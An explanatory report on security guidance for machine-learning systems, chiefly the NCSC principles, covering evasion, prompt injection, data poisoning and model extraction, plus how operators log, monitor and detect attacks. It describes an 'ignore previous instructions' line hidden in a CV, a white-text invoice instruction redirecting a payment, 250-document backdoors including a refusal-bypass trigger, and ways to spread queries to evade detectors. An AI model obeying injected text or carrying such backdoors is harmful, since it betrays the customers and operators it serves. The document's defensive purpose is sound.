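# Security guidelines for machine-learning systems and the duty to detect attacks

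## Attacks on machine-learning systems and the meaning of detection

Machine learning is a way of making software by having a computer find patterns in data instead of having a programmer write out the rules. The result is called a model. The best-known models are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A machine-learning system consists of one or more models and the ordinary software around them, such as a website, a database and the tools a model can call. Attackers target these systems with methods that work on any computer and with others that work only on models. Since the early 2020s, security agencies, standards bodies and legislators have published guidance and rules on protecting these systems.

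Many of those texts contain a detection duty, meaning a requirement or recommendation to notice attacks. It usually falls on the developer, the organisation that creates or adapts a model, or on the operator, the organisation that deploys and runs the system. The duty varies a good deal in practice, partly because some attacks leave clear traces and others leave almost none. A clause headed "monitoring" may cover only record-keeping, and the same sentence can be binding in one document and advisory in another.

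### How a model differs from ordinary software

A programmer writes an ordinary program line by line, so a security fault can be traced to particular lines of code. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a 2023 blog post by Martin R for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a typical case. In March of that year, researchers found that MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, let a remote attacker read any file on the machine that hosted it. A new version soon fixed the fault for users who installed it.

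A model also contains code, but that code mostly describes arithmetic. The model's answers depend on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the training examples. One goal for developers in the NCSC's *Machine learning principles* is to understand that data and labels determine the model's logic. If the model later gives a wrong or dangerous answer, nobody can find the faulty line of code. The developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs or restrict what the surrounding software lets it do, but none of these removes a single fault as cleanly as a patch does.

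The NCSC issued the first version of its machine-learning security principles in August 2022. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* quotes the agency as writing that software security "relies on understanding how a component or system works". In a passage that Tech Monitor reprinted, the NCSC added that such understanding is often difficult with a model and may be impossible.

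Attacks are also harder to detect, because a model under attack returns answers in the usual form and with the usual fluency, whereas a broken program often crashes or writes an error message. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) asks designers how they would notice a sudden rise in the error rate, and warns that "you can't rely on the ML model to do this itself".

Machine-learning systems still face ordinary attacks as well as new ones. Martin R reports that in December 2022 someone uploaded malicious files to a public code library under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework. The files extracted sensitive information from the computers of people who installed them. The victims worked in machine learning, but the attack didn't exploit any property of a model, and standard supply-chain security covers it.

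Several bodies have catalogued the attacks that exploit the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy, last issued in final form as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) and since redrafted under the same title (Hamin, 2026). In a separate paper, the NCSC lists seven classes of attack, including attacks on the hardware that runs a model, and judges many of the dedicated defences immature, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. The NCSC's principles use a simpler division into evasion, poisoning and "privacy attacks", which have two different aims, copying the model and recovering its training data.

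### Evasion and prompt injection

An evasion attack is an input crafted to make a model produce a wrong or forbidden output. In the classic case, x is a photograph that the model labels correctly, and the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the model give x + δ a different label. The change must be smaller than some limit ε, so that a person would overlook it. One way to find δ is to query the model repeatedly, altering the picture slightly each time and keeping the alterations that shift the output toward a different label. This leaves a long series of nearly identical queries in the operator's records.

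However, attackers do not have to run the search on the target. The NCSC warns developers that outsiders who know which open-source model a product is based on can prepare a transfer attack, in which they work out the input on their own copy of that model and send the target only the finished version. The operator then receives a single normal-looking picture. Some defences do not require detection. For example, compressing an incoming image as a JPEG can destroy δ even if no one suspects an attack.

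The pressing form of evasion for language models is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model reads so that the model follows them. The attacker may type the instructions in directly. Martin R describes a researcher who noticed that MathGPT, a service that turned plain-language questions into code, evaluated users' submissions as code. The researcher used this to reach the host system and extract a secret access key. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never interacts with the system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

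David C, a technical director at the NCSC, wrote his post in December 2025 to correct a comparison that security staff often make between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. But a language model receives the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable, and he advises designers to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model.

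If the operator keeps the full text of inputs, that record contains the attack, but the attack can be hard to recognise. A filter that looks for a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" misses the endless ways of rewording it, and NIST (2026) uses a mathematical proof to support a move to continuous monitoring and updating. David C sees more promise in monitoring behaviour. An attacker usually has to refine an injection over several attempts, so failed calls to software tools may reveal the attack early.

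### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. It may make the model perform worse or, more troublingly, create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they tested, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Developers had found scale somewhat reassuring because they assumed an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data. The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger,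 then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, and it failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent.

The same team then poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained the openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. The model still refused without the trigger, and mostly refused when given a similar-looking phrase. Standard evaluations can therefore miss a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the exact trigger will usually see the model refuse as it should.

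These experiments have limits. The researchers chose gibberish because it was easy to measure, and further training on clean data slowly weakened a second backdoor they studied. They also note that the practical difficulty of getting at a company's fine-tuning data has received less study. The attack is still hard to detect, because live traffic contains no sign of it until someone uses the trigger. The evidence is in the dataset, before training, and the NCSC observes that techniques for finding poisoned items there have mostly been tested in academic research.

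### Copying the model and recovering its training data

Model extraction means copying a model by querying it many times and learning from its answers. It uses distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Developers legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own products, but attackers use it without permission, and they don't need to break into a system to do so. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, which OpenAI traced back to July 2026, in which the operators manipulated their exchanges with the model until it output reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

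Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini. The prompts told the model to keep its "thinking content" in the user's language. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign while it was running.

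Extraction can rarely be detected from a single query, but it leaves a pattern across many. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. One typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which thousands of honest customers might also ask. The campaign was detectable because variations on that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. Attackers know this and try to obscure the pattern. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation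 Campaigns* (2026), the companies also spread their queries over several providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign.

Defences have since improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports, on early evidence, a reduction of around 90 to 99 per cent in the data attackers harvested. This is not a detection rate, which no company can calculate because it cannot count the campaigns it failed to notice.

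Attacks that recover training data also work through queries. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, someone could submit a neighbour's medical details to a hospital's diagnostic model, see that it answers with unusual confidence, and infer that the neighbour was a patient there. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct samples of the data itself. The NCSC notes that both attacks usually take repeated queries, often sent much faster than a typical user would send them. An operator can measure the query rate, but an attacker who asks about only one person and sends queries slowly leaves much less evidence.

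### A bank and its supplier

Suppose a bank's mobile app has an assistant that answers customers' questions, reads documents they upload and calls a few software tools, for instance to look up transactions or prepare a payment. The assistant runs on a language model that the bank buys from a supplier and accesses over the internet. The bank has fine-tuned the model on past customer conversations, which an outside contractor collected and labelled. The supplier is the developer and the bank is the operator, but the bank is also a developer for the fine-tuning because it adapts the model. In this example, three things go wrong.

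(a) One customer account sends the assistant 100,000 queries in order to copy the model. Google's threat researchers describe a similar case, in which a commercial competitor wants to imitate a custom model for financial analysis. At one query a second, the queries take just under 28 hours, and no customer could keep up that rate by typing. Spread over thirty days, they arrive every 26 seconds, day and night, which still stands out. If the attacker also spread them across 1,000 accounts, each account would send three or four queries a day and look like a customer asking about a mortgage.

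(b) A customer receives an invoice by email, uploads it to an assistant and asks whether the amount is right. The invoice contains an instruction to the assistant, in white text on a white background, to prepare a payment to a different account. The customer has done nothing wrong and hasn't noticed anything odd.

(c) Someone at the contractor has slipped a few hundred invented conversations into the fine-tuning data. In each one, the assistant skips an identity check right after a certain phrase appears.

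The bank and the supplier see different parts of these attacks. The supplier sees the 100,000 queries as traffic from one client, the bank, unless the bank passes on an identifier for each customer. The bank can count queries per customer, but it cannot tell whether the same attacker is also working through the supplier's other clients. The invoice text passes through both companies' systems, but the failed payment call appears only in the bank's. The tainted conversations came in through the bank's contractor, and the supplier may have had no reason to look at them.

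### Logging, monitoring, detection and incident reporting

Four activities turn up under the single word "monitoring" in much of the guidance. Logging is keeping a record of inputs, outputs and actions, whether or not anyone examines it. Monitoring is examining those records or the live activity, continuously or at intervals. Detection is deciding that particular activity is, or may be, an attack. Incident reporting is telling someone outside the team about it, such as a business partner, an agency or a regulator. In the bank's three cases they look like this:

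| | (a) 100,000 queries | (b) Hidden instructions | (c) Tainted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Store each query with its account and time | Store the document's text, the answer and every tool call | Keep every version of the dataset, with the origin of each item |
| Monitoring | Count queries per account and compare their wording | Look through failed or unusual tool calls | Compare each new version with the last |
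| Detection | Decide that the account is copying the model and is not a busy budgeting app | Decide that the payment request came from the document and not from the customer | Decide that the odd conversations are plants and not labelling mistakes |
| Incident reporting | Tell the supplier | Tell the customer and, where the law demands it, a regulator | Tell the contractor and the supplier |

"Monitor", "log" and "detect" are easily confused. David C advises operators, under the heading "Monitor", to log the model's full input and output, to know what normal operation looks like, and to detect and respond to failed tool calls. This advice is sensible, but it covers three different activities. The NCSC likewise has a principle called "Monitor and log user activity", whose goals also include criteria for anomalous inputs and procedures for handling incidents.

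The difference matters because an organisation can do one of the four and omit the next. Logging alone does not catch attacks, but the NCSC wants enough data kept to investigate a compromise that nobody noticed at the time. Monitoring does not identify attacks without a rule for what counts as suspicious. Detection also produces false alarms, and their number depends on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. If the bank's customers send 50,000 harmless messages a day and the rate is 1 per cent, the detector flags 500 of them, and either a member of staff reads them all or the assistant turns honest customers away. Reporting depends on the other three, because a deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident never begins for an organisation that does not look for incidents.

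After detecting an attack, an operator may slow the account down, block it or, as the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest for suspected extraction, subtly alter the answers so that the attacker's copy of the model is worse. If the detection is wrong, some of these responses harm an honest customer.

### Who writes the guidance and how far it binds

Security agencies write much of the practical guidance. They know a lot about attackers, but their guidance generally does not bind private companies. The NCSC states that its principles "do not provide a checklist" and describes them as help for decision-makers. The September 2026 advisory on extraction is blunter, but the three US agencies still only "recommend" that AI companies detect anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. A company that ignores such advice breaks no rule, though after an incident it may have to explain itself to a customer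 or a court that asks what a careful company would have done.

Standards bodies bring together companies, governments and researchers to agree on more exact requirements. One of them, the European body ETSI, has a baseline standard for AI security, which David C used to organise his advice on prompt injection. Standards are normally voluntary, so their requirements apply to a company only if it chooses to claim conformity.

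Contracts can make either kind of text binding. If the bank's agreement with its supplier names a standard, the supplier has a duty to the bank to meet it, and the bank can sue or leave if the supplier does not. Contracts also bind users. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes unauthorised distillation of Gemini as a breach of Google's terms of service, which can lead to takedowns and legal action. In case (a), the attacker may well be breaking the bank's terms, and if the bank has promised the supplier to prevent misuse, the bank may also be in breach of its agreement with the supplier.

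Legislators make law, which applies to everyone within its scope whether they agreed to it or not, and breaking it usually carries a penalty. The European Union links standards to law through harmonised standards, which are European standards referenced in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding law. The standard remains voluntary because the company may prove compliance another way, but that is generally more work.

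In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement for conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation that a company may decline and still conform. The words are less reliable outside standards. The NCSC writes that operators should keep flagged behaviour for audit, and Google's researchers write that providers of AI models should monitor access for signs of extraction. Both use "should" in its everyday sense, and neither text contains a binding "shall". In a statute, "shall" generally imposes a legal duty, but in a voluntary standard it does not bind a company that never claimed to conform.

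Suppose the bank's contract requires the supplier to conform to a standard under which developers "shall" log queries and "should" analyse the logs for attacks. The supplier would comply with the contract even if it stored all 100,000 queries from case (a) and never looked at them.

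## The British principles for machine-learning security

The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published its principles for machine-learning security in August 2022 and revised them in May 2024. All the detection duties in the principles are recommendations. The NCSC describes what an organisation should be able to notice and names a few techniques, but it sets no thresholds or deadlines, so organisations that follow the advice must work out much of the detail themselves.

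### Readers and purpose

Both editions address anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system with a machine-learning component. This includes both the bank and its supplier, and the NCSC does not divide the work between them. It wants to reach engineers and the managers who accept risks on an organisation's behalf. It cites a survey of practitioners to warn that many people who build models do not know how attackers exploit those models.

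The 2022 edition included a table that listed which principles each group of readers should read. It listed the principle on monitoring and logging queries for machine-learning practitioners, senior decision-makers and IT security staff. It listed the guidance on out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those in the model's training data, and on checking retrained models only for practitioners. A security team that relied on the table would have missed these two techniques, which are among the most likely to raise an alert. The 2024 edition has no such table.

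The NCSC developed the principles by "red teaming" a generic machine-learning workflow, or playing the attacker at each stage. The advice is therefore general enough to cover both image classifiers and language models. Both editions leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because its development process is different. The omission matters more now than it did in 2022, because developers train the leading language models partly in this way.

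Both editions also state that the principles are neither a checklist nor a "comprehensive assurance framework". An assurance framework contains criteria by which an assessor can give a system a grade that customers can rely on. The NCSC does not explain why it did not write one, but its other remarks suggest why doing so would have been hard. It tells readers to fit the principles to their own system and risks, because attackers and consequences differ from case to case. The 2022 edition notes that many of the defences in the academic literature are imperfect or untested outside research. Organisations following a checklist of those defences would have received credit for installing measures that nobody had shown to work in practice.

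Each principle has a list of goals, an explanation and some suggestions for carrying it out. The goals describe a finished state, for example "You can audit use of the system and its inputs and outputs." The bank can hold itself to that goal, but the NCSC provides no test that anyone else could use to decide whether the bank has met it.

The NCSC announced the revision on 22 May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *UK* (2024), a news summary for compliance staff. The revision added material on risks to large language models, strengthened the advice on supply chains and model life cycles, and put more emphasis on designing security in from the start. The NCSC also writes that the principles now underpin the international guidelines on secure AI development it issued with allied agencies in 2023. The passages on detection changed less, though some moved and a few became weaker.

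### Noticing a rise in errors

In Principle 1.2, the NCSC asks designers to plan how they would detect a jump in their model's error rate, since they cannot trust the model to report it. The jump could come from an attack, from inputs unlike the training data or from "data drift", a gradual change in the data the model receives.

The reason for that warning is that an error is a mismatch between an answer and the truth, and the model has no separate access to the truth. If its parameters lead it to misread an invoice, the same parameters produce any assessment it gives of that reading, so evidence of the error has to come from outside the model.

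One source is a person who checks a random sample. Suppose the bank's assistant normally gets 2 per cent of its answers wrong, and staff check 200 answers a day. They usually find about four errors. If the error rate triples, they find about twelve, which would happen by chance alone on fewer than one day in a thousand. The bank would probably know within a day that something had changed, but not whether an attacker had caused it.

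Sampling works for failures that affect many customers, but it is close to useless for the invoice with hidden instructions. Staff who read 200 of 50,000 messages will almost certainly miss the one bad answer.

For such cases, the NCSC suggests layers of controls outside the model to help detect suspicious activity. These can be if-then rules, decision trees or "subjective logic", a way of reasoning with probabilities that accounts for uncertainty. The bank might flag any payment to a new account if the assistant has read an uploaded document in the same session. This rule would catch the invoice even if nobody recognised the hidden text as an attack. It would also flag a customer's first payment to a plumber, so the bank would need a simple way to clear legitimate payments, such as asking the customer to confirm the account number.

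The 2022 edition also suggested using several models with different architectures or training data. The NCSC proposed this to limit damage, but disagreement between the models could also be a sign of an attack. That sign is less reliable if the models were built from the same open-source model, since an attack prepared on the original may fool all of them in the same way.

### Expected inputs, query rates and logs

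Principle 3.2 contains most of the advice on live attacks. Its first goal is for an organisation to know what expected inputs look like and have criteria for anomalous ones. The NCSC does not supply the criteria, because they "will be different for each system", but it advises the team to settle them early in development. For the bank's assistant, expected inputs might be messages of up to a few hundred words, sent mostly in the daytime, and uploads of one or two pages. A criterion has to be something a computer can test, such as "more than twenty uploads in an hour from one account".

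The NCSC explains query rate better than any other signal. Query rate can reveal denial-of-service attacks, searches for inputs that fool the model, and attempts to recover training data. An operator can detect these attacks by counting each account's queries over some period and comparing the count with a limit.

The period over which a limit counts queries greatly affects which attacks it catches. An attacker who sends one query every 26 seconds would stay under a limit of ten a minute, but would send about 3,300 a day and exceed a limit of 500 a day within four hours. A daily limit alone, however, lets an attacker send several hundred queries in a few minutes, which may be enough to refine one evasive input. An operator needs at least two counters to catch both kinds of attack.

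Once a limit is reached, the NCSC suggests throttling, which means restricting how many queries an account may send. If the bank allows each account 500 queries a day, copying the model with 100,000 queries takes one account 200 days. The bank can throttle an account without being sure that an attack is under way, because a false alarm makes an honest customer wait but does little harm. But an attacker with 200 accounts can send all 100,000 queries in one day without exceeding the limit on any account.

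The 2022 edition went a little further by advising operators to collect both the content of queries and data about them, including "frequency and patterns". Patterns can reveal what a simple count misses. If two hundred accounts each send exactly 500 queries, at the same intervals and on the same subject, they look suspicious as a group even though none of them breaks a rule. The explanation in the 2024 edition omits the sentence with this advice. The revised heading also drops the alert system for anomalous behaviour, which the 2022 edition had recommended "if required", and keeps only monitoring and logging. The text below the heading still suggests automated monitoring.

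The 2024 edition adds, perhaps too hopefully, that some suspicious behaviours in prompt injection are already known and that operators can design defences accordingly. David C, writing for the same agency nineteen months later, was much more doubtful about recognising attacks by their wording. He told readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

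Principle 3.2 also calls for logs that can support a later investigation. Suppose an auditor discovers in November that the bank's assistant, whose fine-tuning data included the tainted conversations, sometimes skips an identity check. If the bank has logged the full text of every conversation and the version of the model that answered, it can search the conversations where the check was skipped for a common phrase, then find out which customers were affected and when the behaviour began. It could do none of this with only times and account numbers.

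### Tampered data and retrained models

Several principles deal with changes made away from live traffic. For datasets, the 2022 edition suggested having several people label each item, with a notification whenever their labels differ, and auditing a random sample of labels in purchased data. It also named three techniques for finding or neutralising poisoned items: clustering, which groups similar items so that an odd group stands out; pruning, which removes unnecessary parts of the trained model; and trigger reconstruction, which searches for an input that sets off a hidden behaviour. The NCSC wrote that it could not confidently recommend these techniques and proposed them only as a last resort. The 2024 edition repeats this reservation without naming the techniques.

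Both editions rely more on record-keeping. The NCSC advises developers to use version control, so that they can see who changed a dataset, when and how, and can return to an earlier copy. It also advises them to store a few statistics with each version, such as how many items carry each label. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does, lets the recipient of a dataset check that nobody altered it in transit. This check would not help the bank, because its contractor planted the conversations before delivery and the hash would still match.

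Principle 4.1 concerns continual learning, which the NCSC defines broadly as any case in which data collected during operation affects the model's behaviour. If the bank fine-tunes its assistant every month on the latest customer conversations, it is using continual learning, and its customers can influence the next version. As an example of the risk, the NCSC cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted through their conversations with it.

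The NCSC proposes an alarm that prompts a person to verify a new version of the model if some metric differs by more than a set amount from its value in the original or the previous update. It adds that a retrained model may have lost some correct behaviour, and that developers should treat it as a new model. It also suggests running the old and new versions in parallel, or releasing the new one to a small group first.

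The words "original or previous" leave open which version to compare the model with, and the choice affects which attacks are detected. Suppose the bank measures how often the assistant asks for an identity check in a fixed set of test conversations, and raises an alert when the figure moves by more than two percentage points. An attacker who lowers it by one point a month will never set off an alert based on the previous version, even though the figure will be ten points lower after ten months. Comparison with the original model would raise the alert in the third month. But a model that adapts properly to new products and customers also moves away from the original, so this comparison will produce more false alarms over time. Using both comparisons is sensible, though it means more work for the people who verify.

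The amount of security work depends on how often the model changes. Kate S, the NCSC's research lead for data science, said at the launch of the 2022 edition that some systems produce a new version several times a day and that the security of each version needs a fresh look, Infosecurity Magazine reported. People can hardly verify every version at that pace, and the NCSC lets the organisation decide how often to test manually.

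A divergence alert would also miss the backdoor in the bank's assistant, because the fixed test conversations do not contain its trigger phrase.

### Filters and out-of-distribution detection

Principle 4.2 covers what happens to an input before the model uses it. The NCSC suggests filters that look for hateful words, average the pixel values of images or identify outlying data points. People will probably need to review what the filters remove, and developers may need to update the filters when attackers get around them.

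The same principle recommends out-of-distribution detection. In 2022 the NCSC had put this under the choice of model architecture, reasoning that a complex model trained without enough varied data behaves unreliably over a large range of possible inputs, where attackers can look for weaknesses. Both editions list "maximum softmax probability" and "temperature scaling" as options but give no formula or threshold.

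The technique is easiest to see in a classifier, a model that chooses among fixed labels. Suppose the bank puts a small classifier in front of its assistant to sort messages into three topics: lost cards, payments and mortgages. For each message the classifier computes three raw scores, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + exp(z₃ / T)]

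Here pᵢ is the probability given to topic i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the three probabilities. The detector flags the message if it is below a threshold, say 0.7.

A customer writes "I've lost my card", and the classifier's scores for the three topics are (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the top probability is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94, and the detector lets the message through. Someone else pastes in a soup recipe, and the scores are (1.2, 1.0, 0.8). The exponentials are about 3.32, 2.72 and 2.23, so the top probability is about 0.40. The classifier still puts the recipe under lost cards, because softmax divides all the probability among the three topics, with no option for "none of these". But the detector flags the message because the top probability is low.

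Temperature changes how sharply the probabilities separate:

| Scores | Top probability, T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Developers often choose T by testing the model on labelled examples, so that answers given a probability of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. A different temperature never changes which topic comes first, but it can change what the detector flags. With a threshold of 0.7 and a temperature of 3, the detector flags the lost card as well as the soup, so a developer who changes either the temperature or the threshold has to reconsider the other.

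The method has a serious weakness against a deliberate attacker. The detector measures only how far the leading score is ahead of the rest, not whether the leader is correct. If a message about a payment receives a score of 4 for mortgages, 1 for payments and 0 for lost cards, the top probability is again 0.94 and the wrong answer passes. An attacker searching for an input that produces the wrong label can continue until the model gives that label a high probability. With three topics and the other two scores equal, a lead of about 1.54 is enough to reach 0.7. A backdoor passes for a similar reason, because the poisoned examples may have trained the model to give the attacker's answer with high confidence.

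The NCSC writes that out-of-distribution detection could reveal adversarial attacks "in some cases". It also suggests that developers of complex models explore including an input's distance from the training data in the confidence score. This would help when a model gives a confident answer to an input unlike its training data. It may help less when an attacker has altered a photograph imperceptibly, because the altered picture is very close to the original, at least in pixel distance.

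The technique is also less suited to the assistant's language model than to the small classifier in front of it. A language model applies softmax at every step to choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens, and a low top probability is often harmless there, since a reply might begin equally well with "Your", "The" or "Yes". The model may also process the hidden instruction in the invoice as ordinary text, because it consists of common words in correct English.

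Under principle 3.1, the NCSC advises operators to withhold accuracy scores from ordinary users, because an attacker who can see the probability move after each small change to an input can find an evasive version much sooner. As a compromise, the 2022 edition proposed giving users a plain classification and keeping the detailed figures for internal audit. This suits a bank that runs its own classifier, but a bank that buys a model has to ask whether the supplier will provide the figures.

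### False alarms and human review

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the bank's supplier receives 1,000,000 queries a day from all its clients, and 100 of them are hostile. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the hostile queries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
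| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, slightly under 1 per cent. The detector wrongly flags only one harmless query in a hundred, but there are so many harmless queries that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

Both editions recommend that operators keep flagged behaviour for audit and review it regularly. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes about 337 hours, or the full working day of nearly fifty people. If the supplier has one person read 200 alarms chosen at random, that person will find about two attacks and leave the other 97 unread.

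The supplier has to reduce false alarms, since even a perfect detection rate would add only one real alarm. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and roughly half of all alarms would be real. The obvious way to achieve this is to make the detector less sensitive, for instance by lowering the softmax threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, but it would then miss more attacks.

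Another option is to run a second detector on only the flagged queries. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it keeps 98 of the 99 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Independent errors are hard to achieve, though. For example, a novelist who asks how a bank robber would talk is likely to set off both detectors for the same reason.

Grouping alarms by account may work better. If all 100 hostile queries come from one account, that account sets off about 99 alarms. A harmless account with 100 queries sets off one on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of it setting off ten or more is below one in ten million. The supplier can then send a handful of accounts to a reviewer and leave the isolated alarms in the log. This requires clients such as the bank to pass on an identifier for each customer. The method fails if the attacker spreads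 the queries across 100 accounts, because each one then looks like the thousands of honest accounts with a single alarm.

The two editions differ on human review. In 2022 the NCSC wrote that when the system flags behaviour as suspicious, "humans should be reviewing user behaviour and the system response". Reviewers needed to understand the system well enough to decide whether the user had acted maliciously and whether the model had responded correctly. In 2024 the NCSC says only that human reviewers "can be used" for routine audits or to examine suspicious behaviour. The older text gives better guidance on what a review is for, but the newer one is easier to reconcile with 10,000 alarms a day, since nobody could hire enough people who know the system well to review them all.

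Review also intrudes on customers' privacy, which is another reason to send reviewers fewer alarms. Nearly all the flagged messages come from customers who have done nothing wrong, and at a bank they may contain account details or descriptions of someone's debts. Both editions tell organisations to follow proper procedures when reviewers handle personal data.

### Sharing incidents

Principle 4.3 covers what organisations should do after detection. The NCSC recommends a process for sharing information about incidents securely with the appropriate authorities, and asks organisations to report an incident to the NCSC "if appropriate". The principle does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The NCSC also recommends informing other developers where possible, for example through a case study in MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques and real cases.

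Under the same principle, an organisation should give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities and allow security researchers to publish what they find. This may be the most useful part of the principle for an organisation whose own detection is weak. A researcher who tests the bank's assistant with doctored invoices could find the problem before a criminal does, and the bank would learn of it without having detected anything itself.

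Publishing the details also informs attackers, who may try the same method elsewhere. The NCSC acknowledges this under principle 1.3 and expects that organisations can usually share enough to help others while leaving out the most sensitive points. For example, the supplier can warn its clients that someone is copying its model through many small accounts, so that they can look for the pattern, without revealing exactly how many queries set off its own alarm.

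### Decisions left to the organisation

Nigel Cannings, the founder of the compliance software company Intelligent Voice, told Tech Monitor that the 2022 principles were "not wrong" but "vague", and that they borrowed much from conventional software security. Todd Weiss, an analyst at Futurum Research, valued them for encouraging awareness and critical thinking. The 2024 revision is still vague about detection, and companies can say they follow the principles whether they review their alarms hourly or once a year. There are fair reasons not to prescribe a threshold, since one that suits a bank would be wrong for a hospital, and an attacker could read a published limit and stay just below it. But the NCSC could have shown how to choose one, perhaps with a worked example.

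The NCSC also doesn't specify how long to keep logs. It recommends "an appropriate length of time" and suggests asking for how long the organisation may need to be able to explain or defend what it did on the basis of a model's output. Storage space is rarely the obstacle. At 10 kilobytes for each message and its answer, the bank's 50,000 daily messages take up about 180 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Protecting the logs is harder, because they contain private information that an attacker would like to steal. If the bank deletes them after 90 days for that reason, and someone first used the contractor's phrase six months ago, the bank can no longer trace the earliest victims.

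Speed of response receives the least attention, although it determines how useful detection is. Suppose the bank's only check is a person who reads the alarms at nine each morning. If a copying attack at one query a second begins just after nine, the attacker will have sent 86,400 of the 100,000 queries before the next morning's check. The payment request from the doctored invoice takes a few seconds, so a check on it is useful only if it runs before the money leaves.

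## Joint guidelines from allied security agencies, 2023 to 2025

On 27 November 2023, fifteen months after publishing its first machine-learning principles, the NCSC issued similar guidelines for AI developers with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the backing of 21 other agencies and ministries. The US National Security Agency (NSA) then led work on two narrower documents, one on running AI systems (April 2024) and one on the data used in them (May 2025). All three contain only recommendations. Each leaves more of the work of detecting attacks to the operator than the one before, though the operator can often see less of the model than its supplier can.

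### Signatories and readers

The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists signatories from 18 countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Computing's *UK cyber intelligence leads international standard on safe AI software development* reported that Russia, China and Iran did not sign, and that the NCSC did not disclose which countries had contributed but not signed. The agencies that signed endorsed the text and added their seals, but did not promise to enforce anything.

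The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* is for "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The supplier of the bank's model is a provider, and so is the bank, because the assistant carries the bank's name. The agencies mainly want to reach organisations like the bank, which build on a model that someone else hosts. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W also urges data scientists, managers and risk owners to read the guidelines.

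The bank is also a user of the supplier's model. The agencies write that such users usually lack the visibility or expertise to assess the risks, so the provider of a component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. If the supplier cannot remove a risk, it should tell the bank about it and explain how to use the model safely.

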